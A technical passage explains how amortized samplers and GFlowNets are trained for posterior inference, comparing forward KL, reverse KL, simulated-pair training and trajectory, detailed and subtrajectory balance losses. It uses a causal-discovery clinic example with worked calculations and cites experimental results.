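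The noise shows up in GFlowNet experiments too. Whitammer and colleagues tried importance-weighted forward KL on a molecule task where a perfect sampler's log-probabilities would have a correlation of 1 with the log scores. None of their settings averaged a correlation above 0.1. Da Silva and colleagues had more success with forward KL. On a sequence-building task, it left a larger error than reverse KL (0.23 against 0.16), but the difference disappeared with larger batches. On a mixture of Gaussians, forward KL was clearly better (0.09 against 0.31). Those tasks are small enough that the sampler's draws still reach most of the target. In a space of 10¹⁸ graphs, no batch of practical size would make up for a mode that the sampler never visits.

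### Training on simulated pairs

When the target is a posterior, there is a much cheaper route to forward KL. One draws an explanation x from the prior, simulates a data set D from it, and trains the network to recover x from D. The reason this works is that the pair (x, D) has the same distribution whichever half comes first. Drawing an explanation and then data from it is equivalent to drawing a data set and then an explanation from that data set's posterior. So each simulated pair contains one exact draw from the posterior for its own data set. Averaged over simulated data sets,

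E_D[ KL( p(x | D) ‖ q(x | D) ) ] = −E_{x∼prior} E_{D∼p(D | x)}[ log q(x | D) ] + constant

where q(x | D) is the probability that the network gives x after reading D. The right-hand side is ordinary supervised learning. It involves no importance weights, no Z and no draws from the network.

For the clinic, this would mean drawing a random graph and random strengths for its arrows, simulating a table of patients, and training the network to predict which graph produced the table. Tables like the clinic's would come from each of the three equivalent graphs about equally often. A network that put all its probability on the first graph would incur an unbounded penalty on most of these tables, so training pushes it to give probability to all three. A step-by-step sampler can learn in the same way if the backward policy takes the true graph apart. Reversing those steps gives a trajectory that the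 forward policy should make more probable.

Scientists who fit the parameters of simulators call this method neural posterior estimation. In causal discovery, Lorch and colleagues chose forward KL partly because it needs only a simulator, not a likelihood formula, so they could train on a realistic simulator of gene regulation. Reverse KL needs the marginal likelihood of each graph, which is practical to compute only for simple mechanisms, such as linear ones with Gaussian noise. *DCD-PFN* (2026) builds on the same forward KL loss, but first trains a network to find each column's Markov blanket, the set of other columns that makes the rest irrelevant for predicting that column.

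The third name comes from the wake-sleep algorithm of 1995, which applies when the simulator has unknown parameters. In the sleep phase, the current simulator produces pairs of explanations and data, and the sampler learns to recover the explanations. In the wake phase, the sampler proposes explanations for real data, and the simulator's parameters change to make those explanations and data more probable. Deleu notes that this handles discrete explanations but is not guaranteed to reach the maximum likelihood. *Efficient Inference for Coupled Hidden Markov Models in Continuous Time* (2025) keeps the same sleep phase, but its wake phase picks one of several weighted proposals to update the simulator. The reweighted wake-sleep method criticized by McNamara and colleagues also updates the sampler on real data, and this update requires importance weights. GFlowNet papers use the name more loosely.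 Whitammer and colleagues use "wake-sleep" to mean training the forward policy by forward KL and the backward policy by reverse KL.

Training on simulated pairs requires a prior that can be sampled and a simulator that turns explanations into data, and a binding score for molecules provides neither. The target is always the simulator's posterior, with the sharpness exponent β fixed at 1. This rules out the deliberate sharpening common in molecule design, but it also prevents accidental sharpening.

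A subtler requirement is that simulated data sets often resemble the real one. The inference machine in the 2025 Scientist AI design could learn from simulated pairs, because its theories come from a world model that has already been trained on the data. The world model itself could hardly learn this way, because it would have to draw theories from a prior based on description length, and almost none of them would generate anything like the observations it is supposed to explain.

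### Reliable training versus useful predictions

McNamara, Loper and Regier (2025), in *Globally Convergent Variational Inference*, give a theoretical reason to prefer simulated pairs. If the network outputs the parameters of a distribution from a standard family, such as a Gaussian, the expected forward KL has a single optimum as a function of those outputs. They prove that gradient descent on a sufficiently wide two-layer network comes arbitrarily close to that optimum. Reverse KL has no such guarantee, because it can have many local optima.

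In one of their experiments, a network had to locate five cluster centers from data. The centers come in a fixed order, but any reshuffling of them explains the data nearly as well, which creates many false optima. Forward-KL training put the centers in the right order in all 100 runs. Training by the evidence lower bound, which is equivalent to reverse KL, did so in 2 or 3. In another test, the network had to find the angle by which a set of handwritten digits had been rotated. Forward KL found the correct 260 degrees from every starting point, but a related likelihood-based method often got stuck because several digits look much the same upside down.

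These results show that a sampler trained with reverse KL may settle on a mode much worse than the one it missed. Forward KL reliably finds its single optimum, but the theorem guarantees only that this is the best fit within the chosen family. The independent yes/no choices in the two-part example form a family of this type, and the optimum there is the even spread, with half its draws nearly impossible.

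*Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher and colleagues, 2025) compared the two directions across a range of statistical models, using networks trained to read a data set and output a distribution over the model's parameters. The table gives results for two tasks, both using a transformer with a flexible output distribution. The distance is a squared Wasserstein distance to draws from a Markov chain, and lower is better in every row.

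| | Draws from the prior | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cluster means in 5 dimensions: distance to the chain's draws | 4.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Nonlinear regression with 25 inputs: distance to the chain's draws | 36.5 | 36.3 | 36.0 |
| Nonlinear regression with 25 inputs: prediction error | 832 | 539 | 103 |

Forward KL captured the two-mode posterior over cluster means much better, while reverse KL predicted far better in the nonlinear regression. Mittal and colleagues conclude that reverse KL is superior for prediction and suspect that forward KL suffers from averaging across modes. The middle row calls for caution about what "superior" means here. Both samplers were almost as far from the chain's draws as random draws from the prior, so neither seems to have learned the posterior. (The chain may not have explored it well either, as they acknowledge.)

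This is probably because many different parameter settings of a nonlinear model make nearly the same predictions. A sampler that settles on one of them therefore loses little predictive accuracy, while one that also covers the space between them produces settings that fit the data poorly. Dropping two of the clinic's three graphs would also leave predictions of new patients' columns unchanged, but it would give the wrong confidence about the effect of relieving stress.

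### When real data do not look simulated

Training on simulated pairs covers the posterior's modes on average over simulated data sets, but this coverage isn't guaranteed for a data set that the simulator would rarely or never produce. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) calls the mismatch between real data and the simulator's output the simulation gap, and notes that even a moderate gap can harm accuracy and calibration. According to *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026), the network has to extrapolate in such cases and often becomes overconfident. So a sampler trained with a mass-covering loss may still put nearly all its probability on one explanation of the real data.

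Every statistical method suffers when its model is wrong, but a converged Markov chain still returns the posterior of the assumed model. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for amortized inference, warns that a network can drift away from even that posterior and produce output that reflects its training data and architecture. The reported uncertainty may then not correspond to any coherent use of Bayes' rule.

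Reverse KL partly addresses model mismatch, because its derivation works for data sets from any source. Mittal and colleagues could therefore train on data from the true process while scoring explanations with the wrong model. In one test, the data came from a Gaussian process and the assumed model was a different nonlinear regression. Forward KL trained on simulated data had a prediction error of 8.6. Reverse KL had an error of 0.12 on the same simulated data and 0.055 when trained on data from the true process. The mismatch doesn't explain the whole gap between the two objectives, since forward KL also did badly on nonlinear regression when the assumed model was correct. Cleaner evidence of the mismatch's effect is the drop of about half in reverse KL's error when it switched to data from the true process.

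Work on causal discovery has mostly kept the simulated pairs and tried to broaden the simulator. Dhir and colleagues found that a single network trained on a mixture of simulators did about as well on each as networks trained for that simulator alone. Later results suggest that some mismatches matter more than others:

- *CauScale* (2026) coped well with types of graph absent from its training data but was more sensitive to new kinds of noise and new functions linking cause to effect.
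- *Arrow* (2026) still gave relatively strong predictions when the type of graph, the functions and the noise all changed at once.
- *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks* (2025) far outperformed older methods on synthetic graphs, but did slightly worse than PC, a classical method based on independence tests, on data from real physical devices. The paper suspects that its network's training data resembled the synthetic graphs more closely.

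These tests mainly measure how accurately a network predicts directed edges, so they provide little evidence about whether it assigns the right probabilities to competing graphs. AVICI matched BCNP fairly closely on some of these measures even though it sampled graphs with cycles.

Another option is to correct the network's first proposal for the data at hand. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) did this with real radio measurements and a simulator known to be imperfect. After the network made its estimate, a Markov chain searched for parameter values whose simulated data resembled the measurements, comparing the two through summaries learned by a network. This markedly improved the predictions, and the paper suggests that the learned summaries generalize to unfamiliar data better than the network's posterior does.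 The correction loses part of the benefit of amortization because the chain must run again for every new data set.

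## Training with trajectory balance

Reverse KL rarely corrects what the sampler's own draws miss, and forward KL needs draws from the target or from a simulator. Trajectory balance is a loss that works on complete trajectories from any source. *Trajectory balance* (Bengio and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for GFlowNets, and researchers still compare newer methods against it. On the sampler's own draws, the loss pushes in the same direction as reverse KL and is therefore mode-seeking, but on other trajectories it can behave very differently.

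### The balance condition

Setting the log-ratio error δ(τ) to zero and rearranging gives the trajectory balance condition:

Z · P_F(τ) = R(x) · P_B(τ | x)

On the left side, the forward policy divides the total score Z among trajectories. On the right side, the backward policy divides the score of one finished explanation among the ways of building it. In the clinic's example, the graph sleep → stress → pain has 6 of the 20 units and can be built in two orders, so an even backward policy gives each order 3 units.

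If the condition holds on every trajectory, the sampler draws explanations in proportion to their scores. To see this, add up both sides over all trajectories that end in x. The forward probabilities add up to P_F(x), the sampler's total probability of drawing x. The backward probabilities add up to one, because the backward policy always takes x apart in some order. This leaves

Z · P_F(x) = R(x)

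and therefore P_F(x) = R(x)/Z, which is the target.

The proof also works if Z is not known in advance. Suppose the condition holds on every trajectory with some positive number in place of Z. Adding up the last equation over all explanations shows that this number equals the sum of the scores, so satisfying the condition everywhere gives the correct normalizing constant without computing that sum directly.

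Trajectory balance works with any backward policy, and each one determines a single correct forward policy. The choice affects the order in which the sampler adds a graph's edges, but not how often it draws that graph. A backward policy that removes edges uniformly at random requires the sampler to build each graph in every possible order equally often, while one that always removes edges in a fixed sequence requires it to build each graph in a single order.

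### The loss and the training loop

Training replaces Z with a learned estimate, Z_θ, and squares the resulting error:

L(τ) = ( log [ Z_θ P_F(τ) / ( R(x) P_B(τ | x) ) ] )² = ( δ(τ) + c )²,  with c = log( Z_θ / Z )

The middle expression contains only quantities that a computer can evaluate. The last one splits the error into the sampler's own error, δ, and an offset c that is the same for every trajectory. The loop then runs as follows:

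1. Draw a batch of complete trajectories from the forward policy, or from a more random version of it.
2. For each trajectory, add up the logs of the forward step probabilities, do the same for the backward ones, and compute the log score of the finished explanation.
3. Add log Z_θ, compute each trajectory's error, square it and average over the batch.
4. Holding the drawn trajectories fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the network's weights and log Z_θ, and take a small step downhill.
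5. Draw a new batch from the updated sampler and repeat.

Suppose the clinic's sampler builds sleep → stress → pain in one particular order with probability 0.10, and Z_θ starts at 1. The error is log(1 × 0.10 / (6 × 0.5)), or about −3.4. Most of that comes from the poor estimate of Z, since log(1/20) is about −3.0. The update raises the probability of these steps and log Z_θ. Once Z_θ reaches 20, the remaining error of −0.41 comes from the sampler's step probabilities.

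Until log Z_θ is close to log Z, all trajectories look too rare or all look too frequent, which obscures the differences between them. Whitammer and colleagues therefore gave log Z_θ a higher learning rate than the policies, for instance 0.1 versus 0.001 on a grid task. Even that can be too slow for a large table of data, where log Z might be around −5,000. The common optimizer Adam moves a parameter by roughly its learning rate at each step, so at 0.1 it would need about 50,000 steps to reach that value from zero. Starting log Z_θ near a typical log score avoids most of this delay.

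Another practical problem is that errors in log probability add up along a trajectory before the loss squares them. If every step probability is 10% too high, a graph with two edges (three steps, counting the decision to stop) has an error of about 0.29 and a loss of 0.08. A graph with 20 edges has an error of 2.0 and a loss of 4.0. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (2026) warns that this can leave short trajectories with too little gradient, and normalizes the loss by trajectory length.

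### Why on-policy training follows reverse KL

The loss penalizes drawing a trajectory ten times too often as much as drawing it ten times too rarely. Training on the sampler's own draws is nevertheless mode-seeking, because the expected gradient for the forward policy is then exactly twice that of reverse KL. Whitammer and colleagues proved this gradient result in the paper that connected GFlowNets to variational inference, and Zimmermann and colleagues derived it independently.

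The proof takes three lines. For a fixed trajectory, only log P_F(τ) depends on the forward policy's weights, so the chain rule gives

∇L(τ) = 2 ( δ(τ) + c ) ∇log P_F(τ)

Averaging over the sampler's draws gives

E_{τ∼P_F}[ ∇L(τ) ] = 2 E_{τ∼P_F}[ δ(τ) ∇log P_F(τ) ] + 2c · E_{τ∼P_F}[ ∇log P_F(τ) ]

The last average is zero, because it is the gradient of a total probability that always equals one. The remaining term is twice the score-function formula for reverse KL, so

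E_{τ∼P_F}[ ∇L(τ) ] = 2 ∇KL(P_F ‖ p)

The factor of two only doubles the learning rate, so on-policy trajectory balance behaves like reverse KL. In the earlier example with two independent yes/no parts, it would settle on the same collapsed sampler, which draws "both yes" 95% of the time. Fawkes and Hartford show that replacing the square with other functions gives the gradients of other divergences in the same way.

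The equality depends on holding the trajectories fixed while computing the gradient, which ignores how the weights affect which trajectories the sampler draws. It makes sense to leave this effect out, because the full gradient, which includes it, can lower the average loss by steering the sampler away from trajectories with large errors, as Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026) show in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*. In one of their examples, two trajectories have errors of −3 and 1, and the sampler takes them 25% and 75% of the time. The full gradient is zero there, so training can stall, although the target probabilities are about 95% and 5%.

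### The learned constant as a baseline

The offset c drops out of the expected gradient, so an inaccurate Z_θ does not bias on-policy training of the forward policy. But it affects the gradient's noise, because log Z_θ has the same role as the baseline in reverse-KL training. Whitammer and colleagues show that plain gradient descent on log Z_θ is equivalent to using a running average of past batches as the baseline. With a fixed backward policy and on-policy samples, trajectory balance and reverse KL therefore differ only in how they reduce noise.

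At the solution, every trajectory has an error of zero, so every update is zero and the noise disappears. The score-function estimate without a baseline is still noisy there.

A learned constant is not the only option. The quantity

u(τ) = log P_F(τ) − log R(x) − log P_B(τ | x)

equals −log Z on every trajectory when the balance condition holds. Training can therefore minimize the variance of u within a batch and drop Z_θ altogether. Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020), in *VarGrad*, introduced half this variance as the log-variance loss. They proved that its gradient equals that of reverse KL if the draws come from the sampler and stay fixed during differentiation. Computed on a batch, it gives the same update as the score-function method with a leave-one-out baseline (the average over the other draws). They also found that this baseline is close to the best possible one when the KL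 divergence is either very large or very small, which typically means early and late in training.

The batch version avoids the slow start of log Z_θ and is convenient for a sampler that takes the data as an input, since every data set has its own Z. But it needs several trajectories for each data set. The two versions seem to be about equally accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues compared a learned constant with a leave-one-out baseline on Ising models, which are grids of spins whose neighbors tend to align or oppose each other, and found no significant difference.

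*Improved sampling via learned diffusions* (2023) points out that the log-variance gradient has no noise at the solution, while the usual gradient estimate for the paper's KL-based loss still does. However, *Rethinking Losses for Diffusion Bridge Samplers* (2025) notes that studies favoring the log-variance loss over reverse KL computed the reverse-KL gradient by differentiating through every sampling step, which can make gradients vanish or explode. Those studies therefore compared gradient estimators as well as losses, and they do not show that the log-variance loss is less mode-seeking on the sampler's own draws.

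On-policy training also gives log Z_θ a systematic error. It settles where the average of δ + c is zero, and the average of δ over the sampler's draws is the reverse KL, so

log Z_θ = log Z − KL(P_F ‖ p)

Suppose the clinic's sampler has collapsed on the graph sleep → stress → pain and adds its two edges in either order equally often. Its reverse KL is log(1/0.3), so Z_θ settles at 20 × 0.3 = 6, the score of the only graph it draws. Every trajectory it takes then satisfies the balance condition with Z_θ in place of Z, so training stops changing the sampler.

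### Learning the backward policy

The causal-graph and molecule experiments kept the backward policy fixed, but it can also be trained. Whitammer and colleagues found that this greatly sped up training on a 64 × 64 grid, where the sampler starts in one corner and moves one cell at a time. Only one forward policy matches a fixed backward policy, so the sampler has to approach that one, but when both policies are trained, they can converge to any of many matching pairs. The learned policies tended to make all the moves in one direction before any in the other, which is probably easier for a network to represent.

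The forward policy still follows the reverse-KL gradient at every step, provided the two policies have separate weights. The backward policy does not. For its weights, the two expected gradients on the sampler's draws are

- reverse KL: −E_{τ∼P_F}[ ∇log P_B(τ | x) ]
- trajectory balance: −2 E_{τ∼P_F}[ ( δ(τ) + c ) ∇log P_B(τ | x) ]

Reverse KL always makes the backward policy more likely to retrace the sampler's trajectories. Trajectory balance does this only for trajectories with a positive error, and makes retracing less likely for those with a negative error. The offset c no longer cancels, because the average is over trajectories drawn from the forward policy while the gradient is taken with respect to the backward policy. Whitammer and colleagues show that training the backward policy in effect minimizes the sum of the average of δ² and 2c times the reverse KL. If log Z_θ has settled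 at its on-policy value, the gradient of this sum equals the gradient of the variance of δ.

This may explain a result that seems to conflict with the proof. On a 128 × 128 grid with four modes and a learned backward policy, Whitammer and colleagues report that trajectory balance found all four modes and modeled them precisely. They say the reverse-KL objectives can reach a low loss without finding every mode, while forward KL found the modes faster but modeled them less accurately. Since the forward policy has the same expected gradient under trajectory balance and reverse KL, the advantage over on-policy reverse KL probably comes from the backward policy or from lower noise. The result therefore does not justify expecting the same advantage with a fixed backward policy.

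If the two policies share weights, even the forward half of the equality fails, because changing the shared weights changes both sides of the balance condition. Sharing weights is common in practice. In the original grid experiments, the networks for the two policies shared every layer except the last.

### Training on other trajectories

Trajectory balance amounts to a regression with a target error of zero on each trajectory. The source of the trajectories determines how much weight each error gets, but a sampler with zero error on every trajectory has zero loss under any source. If the source can produce every trajectory, no other sampler has zero loss. Off-policy training therefore keeps the correct solution without importance weights.

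Reverse KL does need importance weights, because its formula is an average over the sampler's own draws. A trajectory's weight is a product of one ratio per step, and its variance typically grows exponentially with the number of steps. Whitammer and colleagues compared the methods on small causal-discovery problems, with tables of 100 rows and up to five columns, for which they could compute the exact posterior. They kept the backward policy fixed. The numbers below are Jensen–Shannon divergences from the posterior, a symmetric measure that is zero for a perfect match.

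| | 3 columns | 4 columns | 5 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, off-policy with importance weights | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |

The on-policy rows agree to within the variation between runs, as the proof predicts. Off-policy training cut the error of trajectory balance by a factor of more than 500 with five columns, and roughly doubled the error of reverse KL. On-policy training did badly with five columns, even though there are only about 29,000 possible graphs. Off-policy trajectory balance also fitted the target best on a molecule task, especially when the sharpness exponent was high.

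Without importance weights, the expected gradient is no longer that of reverse KL. If the training trajectories come from a distribution μ, it is

E_{τ∼μ}[ ∇L(τ) ] = 2 E_{τ∼μ}[ ( δ(τ) + c ) ∇log P_F(τ) ]

The choice of μ matters most when the network cannot satisfy the condition everywhere, because μ then determines which errors remain. For example, when the sampler that must choose two yes/no parts independently is trained on its own draws, trajectory balance leads to the collapsed solution. If the four cases instead appear equally often in training, the loss has a single minimum, where the sampler gives each case a probability of 25%. The same loss can therefore produce the typical failure of either reverse or forward KL, depending only on the training trajectories.

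The offset c also starts to matter, because the average of ∇log P_F(τ) over μ is generally not zero. Suppose a sampler already draws two equally good explanations equally often, but log Z_θ is too high by 1 and 90% of the training trajectories build the first explanation. Both explanations then seem to be drawn too often, and training pushes the sampler away from the first because it appears more often in the training trajectories. This effect lasts until log Z_θ has come down and the sampler has recovered.

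*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) gives a general version of this for language models. It proves that a broad class of off-policy updates can leave the optimal policy unchanged only if, at that policy, the updates use whole-trajectory importance weights or combine a KL penalty with exactly the right baseline. In the notation used here, that baseline is the KL weight times log Z. Averaging over several answers to the same prompt gives this baseline, much as in the batch version of trajectory balance. The paper also shows that deliberately shifting the baseline makes training more cautious about answers that the data cover poorly. That can help when the goal is high reward, but it moves a sampler of explanations away from its target.

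Off-policy training can also reach zero loss with the wrong sampler if its trajectories cover only part of the space. Suppose the trajectories build only the clinic's three good graphs, each with a score of 6. The loss is zero if the sampler draws each graph with probability 0.30 and Z_θ is 20. It is also zero if the sampler draws each with probability 0.10 and Z_θ is 60, whatever the sampler does with the other 70% of its draws. Forward KL avoids this problem because its loss always falls when probability moves from other graphs to those that appear in training.

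This probably explains a result in Zimmermann and colleagues, who trained samplers on a two-spiral pattern using different mixtures of the sampler's own trajectories and trajectories made by taking target examples apart. With an even mixture, trajectory balance did slightly better than a matching mixture of the two KL divergences (a negative log-likelihood of 20.12 against 20.15, where lower is better). With target examples alone, trajectory balance worsened to 20.99, while forward KL scored 20.17. The sampler's own draws expose any probability it has put in the wrong place.

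### A missing explanation

This example compares how strongly each method responds when the sampler almost never produces one of the explanations. Two explanations each have a target probability of 0.5, but the sampler gives the second a probability of only 0.001. It chooses between them in one step, using a softmax function to turn two logits (the network's raw outputs) into probabilities. The errors for the first and second explanations are δ₁ = log(0.999/0.5) ≈ 0.69 and δ₂ = log(0.001/0.5) ≈ −6.21.

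Raising the second logit by a small amount raises the log-probability of the second explanation by 0.999 times that amount, and lowers that of the first by 0.001 times that amount. The upward pull on the second logit, which is the negative of the gradient, is then:

- **Reverse KL:** 0.001 × 6.21 × 0.999 + 0.999 × 0.69 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0069
- **On-policy trajectory balance:** twice this, or about 0.014
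- **Forward KL:** 0.5 × 0.999 − 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.499
- **Trajectory balance on evenly drawn trajectories, with the true Z:** 2 × (0.5 × 6.21 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0.69 × 0.001) ≈ 6.2

Evenly drawn trajectories make the pull about 450 times as strong as on-policy ones, with the same loss and the same sampler. The gap widens as the explanation becomes rarer. If the sampler gave it a probability of one in a billion, the pull would be about 0.00000004 under on-policy trajectory balance, 0.5 under forward KL and 20 under trajectory balance on even draws. On-policy training multiplies a growing error by a probability that shrinks much faster. (The figure of 6.2 depends on Z_θ. It would be 6.9 if log Z_θ still had its on-policy value, and 3.5 once log Z_θ had adjusted to the even draws.)

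The on-policy figure is an average, and almost no single batch is close to it. A batch of 64 draws misses the second explanation with probability 0.999⁶⁴, or about 94%. In the batch version of the loss, all 64 values of u are then identical, so the variance and the gradient are exactly zero. With a learned constant that has settled, the pull in such a batch is about 0.00001. If the true Z were known, the pull would be about 0.0014, because the first explanation's score would account for only half of Z, which would show that the sampler draws it too often. On-policy training loses this evidence because log Z_θ is fitted to what the sampler already draws.

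In this example, the second explanation eventually recovers. Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that, with exact averages and a separate adjustable logit for every trajectory, on-policy trajectory balance converges to the target from any starting point that gives every trajectory some probability. By their formula for two trajectories, the second explanation would need about 45,000 steps to rise from 0.1% to 25%, using plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 and log Z_θ kept up to date. It would need about 1,800 steps if the trajectories were drawn evenly.

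Real samplers are harder to train because they build explanations in many steps, and training can reinforce the early steps of the explanations they already draw. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) describes how a few high-scoring trajectories can dominate the updates. Many trajectories share their first steps, so those steps become more and more probable while the alternatives get little training. An explanation that begins differently can then become extremely rare even though no update involved it directly.

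Taking occasional random actions does not always prevent this. Dall'Antonia and colleagues trained a sampler with trajectory balance to match two concentric rings on a 31 × 31 grid, starting from the center and taking a random action 10% of the time. The outer ring has four times the radius of the inner one and holds roughly four-fifths of the target's probability. After 2,600 updates with 1,024 trajectories each, about 64% of the sampler's probability was still in the wrong place, which suggests it had missed most of the outer ring. Their method of giving extra weight to trajectories with negative errors reduced this to 11%.

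Sampling uniformly is easy with two explanations but useless with 10¹⁸ graphs, because nearly all the samples would be graphs with negligible target probability. The loss would still penalize the sampler for giving one of those graphs a probability of 10⁻³⁰ when the target is 10⁻²⁷. Trajectory balance can strongly correct the sampler for missing an explanation once a trajectory leads to it, but finding that trajectory is a separate exploration problem.

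## Training on single steps or partial trajectories

Trajectory balance gives one error for a whole trajectory, so it doesn't identify which steps were too probable or too improbable. Detailed balance computes an error for every step, and subtrajectory balance computes one for every stretch of consecutive steps. Both require estimates of the total score reachable from each partial explanation, which can be wrong. Both still follow reverse KL when trained on the sampler's own draws, so they remain mode-seeking in that setting.

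### A flow for each partial explanation

One can picture the total score Z as water that enters at the empty graph and divides at every building step, until each finished graph x receives R(x) units. The flow F(s) is the amount that passes through the partial graph s. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) introduced the detailed balance condition, under which the forward and backward policies agree on the flow along each step from s to s′:

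F(s) · P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) · P_B(s | s′)

At the end of a trajectory, the score R(x) replaces F(s′). Multiplying the condition over all steps of a trajectory cancels the intermediate flows and leaves Z · P_F(τ) = R(x) · P_B(τ | x), which is trajectory balance. A sampler that satisfies detailed balance on every step therefore draws explanations in proportion to their scores.

In training, a network estimates the flow of each partial explanation alongside the step probabilities. The loss for one step is

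L(s → s′) = ( log [ F(s) P_F(s′ | s) / ( F(s′) P_B(s | s′) ) ] )²

One can work out the correct flows for the clinic's 25 graphs by hand, starting from the finished graphs. Suppose the backward policy removes edges at random and the sixteen worst graphs split their total score of 0.2 equally. The empty graph then has a flow of 20, the graph with only sleep → stress has 3.33, and sleep → stress → pain has 6.1, of which 6 stops there and 0.1 goes on to a third edge. The two-edge graph has more flow than the one-edge graph because half of its flow comes from adding the edges in the other order, with stress → pain first.

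### The errors along a three-step trajectory

The same condition applies to any stretch of steps from s_i to s_j, with products of step probabilities in place of single ones. A trajectory of n steps contains n(n+1)/2 such stretches. In *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability*, Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2022) average the squared errors over all of them, weighting each in proportion to λ^(j−i). (This λ is unrelated to the KL weight.) The objective becomes detailed balance as λ approaches zero, because only single steps count, and trajectory balance as λ goes to infinity, because only the whole trajectory counts.

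Whitammer and colleagues had already sketched a version of this in the paper that introduced trajectory balance. They suggested learning flows only at selected states, or "hubs", and computing errors between one hub and the next. Detailed balance makes every state a hub, while trajectory balance uses only the start state.

The clinic's running example adds sleep → stress, then adds stress → pain, then stops. The forward probabilities of these three steps are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8, and the backward probabilities are 1, 0.5 and 1. The table gives the log errors for all six stretches, first with the correct flows for the one-edge and two-edge graphs and then with wrong ones. The starting flow is 20 in both cases.

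| Stretch | Weight at λ = 0.9 | Flows 3.33 and 6.1 (correct) | Flows 5 and 5 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edge | 17.8% | +0.41 | 0 |
| Second edge | 17.8% | −0.60 | 0 |
| Stop | 17.8% | −0.21 | −0.41 |
| Both edges | 16.0% | −0.20 | 0 |
| Second edge and stop | 16.0% | −0.81 | −0.41 |
| Whole trajectory | 14.4% | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| **Detailed balance loss, averaged over steps** | | 0.19 | 0.05 |
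| **Subtrajectory balance loss** | | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| **Trajectory balance loss** | | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The error for the second edge, for instance, is log(3.33 × 0.5 / (6.1 × 0.5)), or −0.60. With correct flows, the step errors give the right corrections. The first step is too probable (0.25 instead of 0.17), and the other two are not probable enough (they should be 0.92 and 0.98). Trajectory balance uses only the total error, −0.41, so on this trajectory it raises all three probabilities, including the first. Other trajectories that begin with the same edge lower that probability again, but the corrections take many draws to average out.

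With the wrong flows, both early steps have zero loss even though neither probability is right. All of the error is in the decision to stop, the only step whose loss includes the score. The next update raises the flow estimate for the two-edge graph, which creates an error one step earlier, and later updates move the error back to the start in the same way. The detailed balance loss is lower with the wrong flows than with the correct ones, so a low loss early in training is weak evidence of a good sampler.

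Subtrajectory balance takes little more computation than the other two losses. Madan and colleagues point out that the network runs only once for each partial explanation, and that only the arithmetic on its outputs grows with the square of the length.

Some samplers don't need a separate flow estimate. If the sampler can stop at any partial explanation, as it can with causal graphs, detailed balance for the stopping step gives F(s) = R(s) / P_F(stop | s). Substituting this into the condition for adding an edge leaves only scores and step probabilities:

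R(s) · P_F(s′ | s) · P_F(stop | s′) = R(s′) · P_B(s | s′) · P_F(stop | s)

This is how Deleu and colleagues cancelled Z in their 2022 causal-graph sampler.

### Why shorter pieces are still mode-seeking

Suppose the sampler has reached a partial explanation s. The current flow estimates imply a target for its next step:

q(s′ | s) = F(s′) P_B(s | s′) / (the sum of the same product over all possible next steps)

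Since F(s) and this sum are the same for every next step, they only add a constant to the error. The constant drops out of the average gradient, just as the offset c did for trajectory balance. With the flows held fixed, the average over the sampler's own next steps is

E_{s′∼P_F}[ ∇L(s → s′) ] = 2 ∇KL( P_F(· | s) ‖ q(· | s) )

Each step thus has its own small reverse-KL problem. A step that the sampler almost never takes contributes almost nothing to the gradient, however much flow lies beyond it.

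*Beyond Squared Error* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind using cuts. A cut is a set of steps, partial trajectories or complete trajectories such that every complete trajectory contains at least one of them. A minimal cut has the smallest possible total flow, which is Z. The set of all first steps and the set of all complete trajectories are both minimal cuts.

The forward and backward policies each divide the flow among the pieces of a minimal cut, and a KL divergence can compare the two divisions. If training weights each piece by the learned forward flow through it, multiplied by the total weight of the minimal cuts that contain it, the squared loss has the same expected gradient for the forward policy as a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences, one for each cut. Trajectory balance uses a single cut of complete trajectories. Detailed balance uses one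 cut for each step number, after padding shorter trajectories with dummy steps, and subtrajectory balance uses one for each pair of start and end points.

Whitammer and colleagues had proved the squared-loss case for partial trajectories between layers of the building graph in their paper on variational inference. Both results assume that training picks starting points in proportion to the learned flows. Ordinary on-policy training picks them in proportion to how often the sampler visits them, which can be quite different from the learned flows while those flows are still wrong. This changes the weight on each starting point, but the divergence from each starting point is still a reverse KL.

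The learned flows can also spread the effects of a collapse to earlier steps. Niu, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training*, prove that if the sampler stays fixed, the flows that balance on average over its own draws satisfy

log F(s) = log F*(s) − KL( P_F(rest | s) ‖ P_B(rest | s) )

where F* is the correct flow and "rest" is the remainder of the trajectory after s. Every partial explanation therefore has the same kind of shortfall that on-policy training gives to log Z_θ.

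The graph with only stress → sleep, for example, leads to two of the clinic's three good graphs and has a correct flow of about 6.3. If the sampler always continues to pain → stress → sleep and stops, the flow estimate settles at 3, half of that graph's score. This estimate undervalues the step from the empty graph to stress → sleep by more than half. Training then makes that step rarer too, so the sampler has even fewer chances to find the other good graph.

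### Noise, bias and distance from the score

The main benefit of training on shorter pieces is a less noisy gradient. When trajectory balance corrects an early step, the error also depends on the later steps, which vary from draw to draw. A learned flow replaces the later steps' contribution with an estimate of its average. This reduces the noise but biases the gradient whenever the estimate is wrong.

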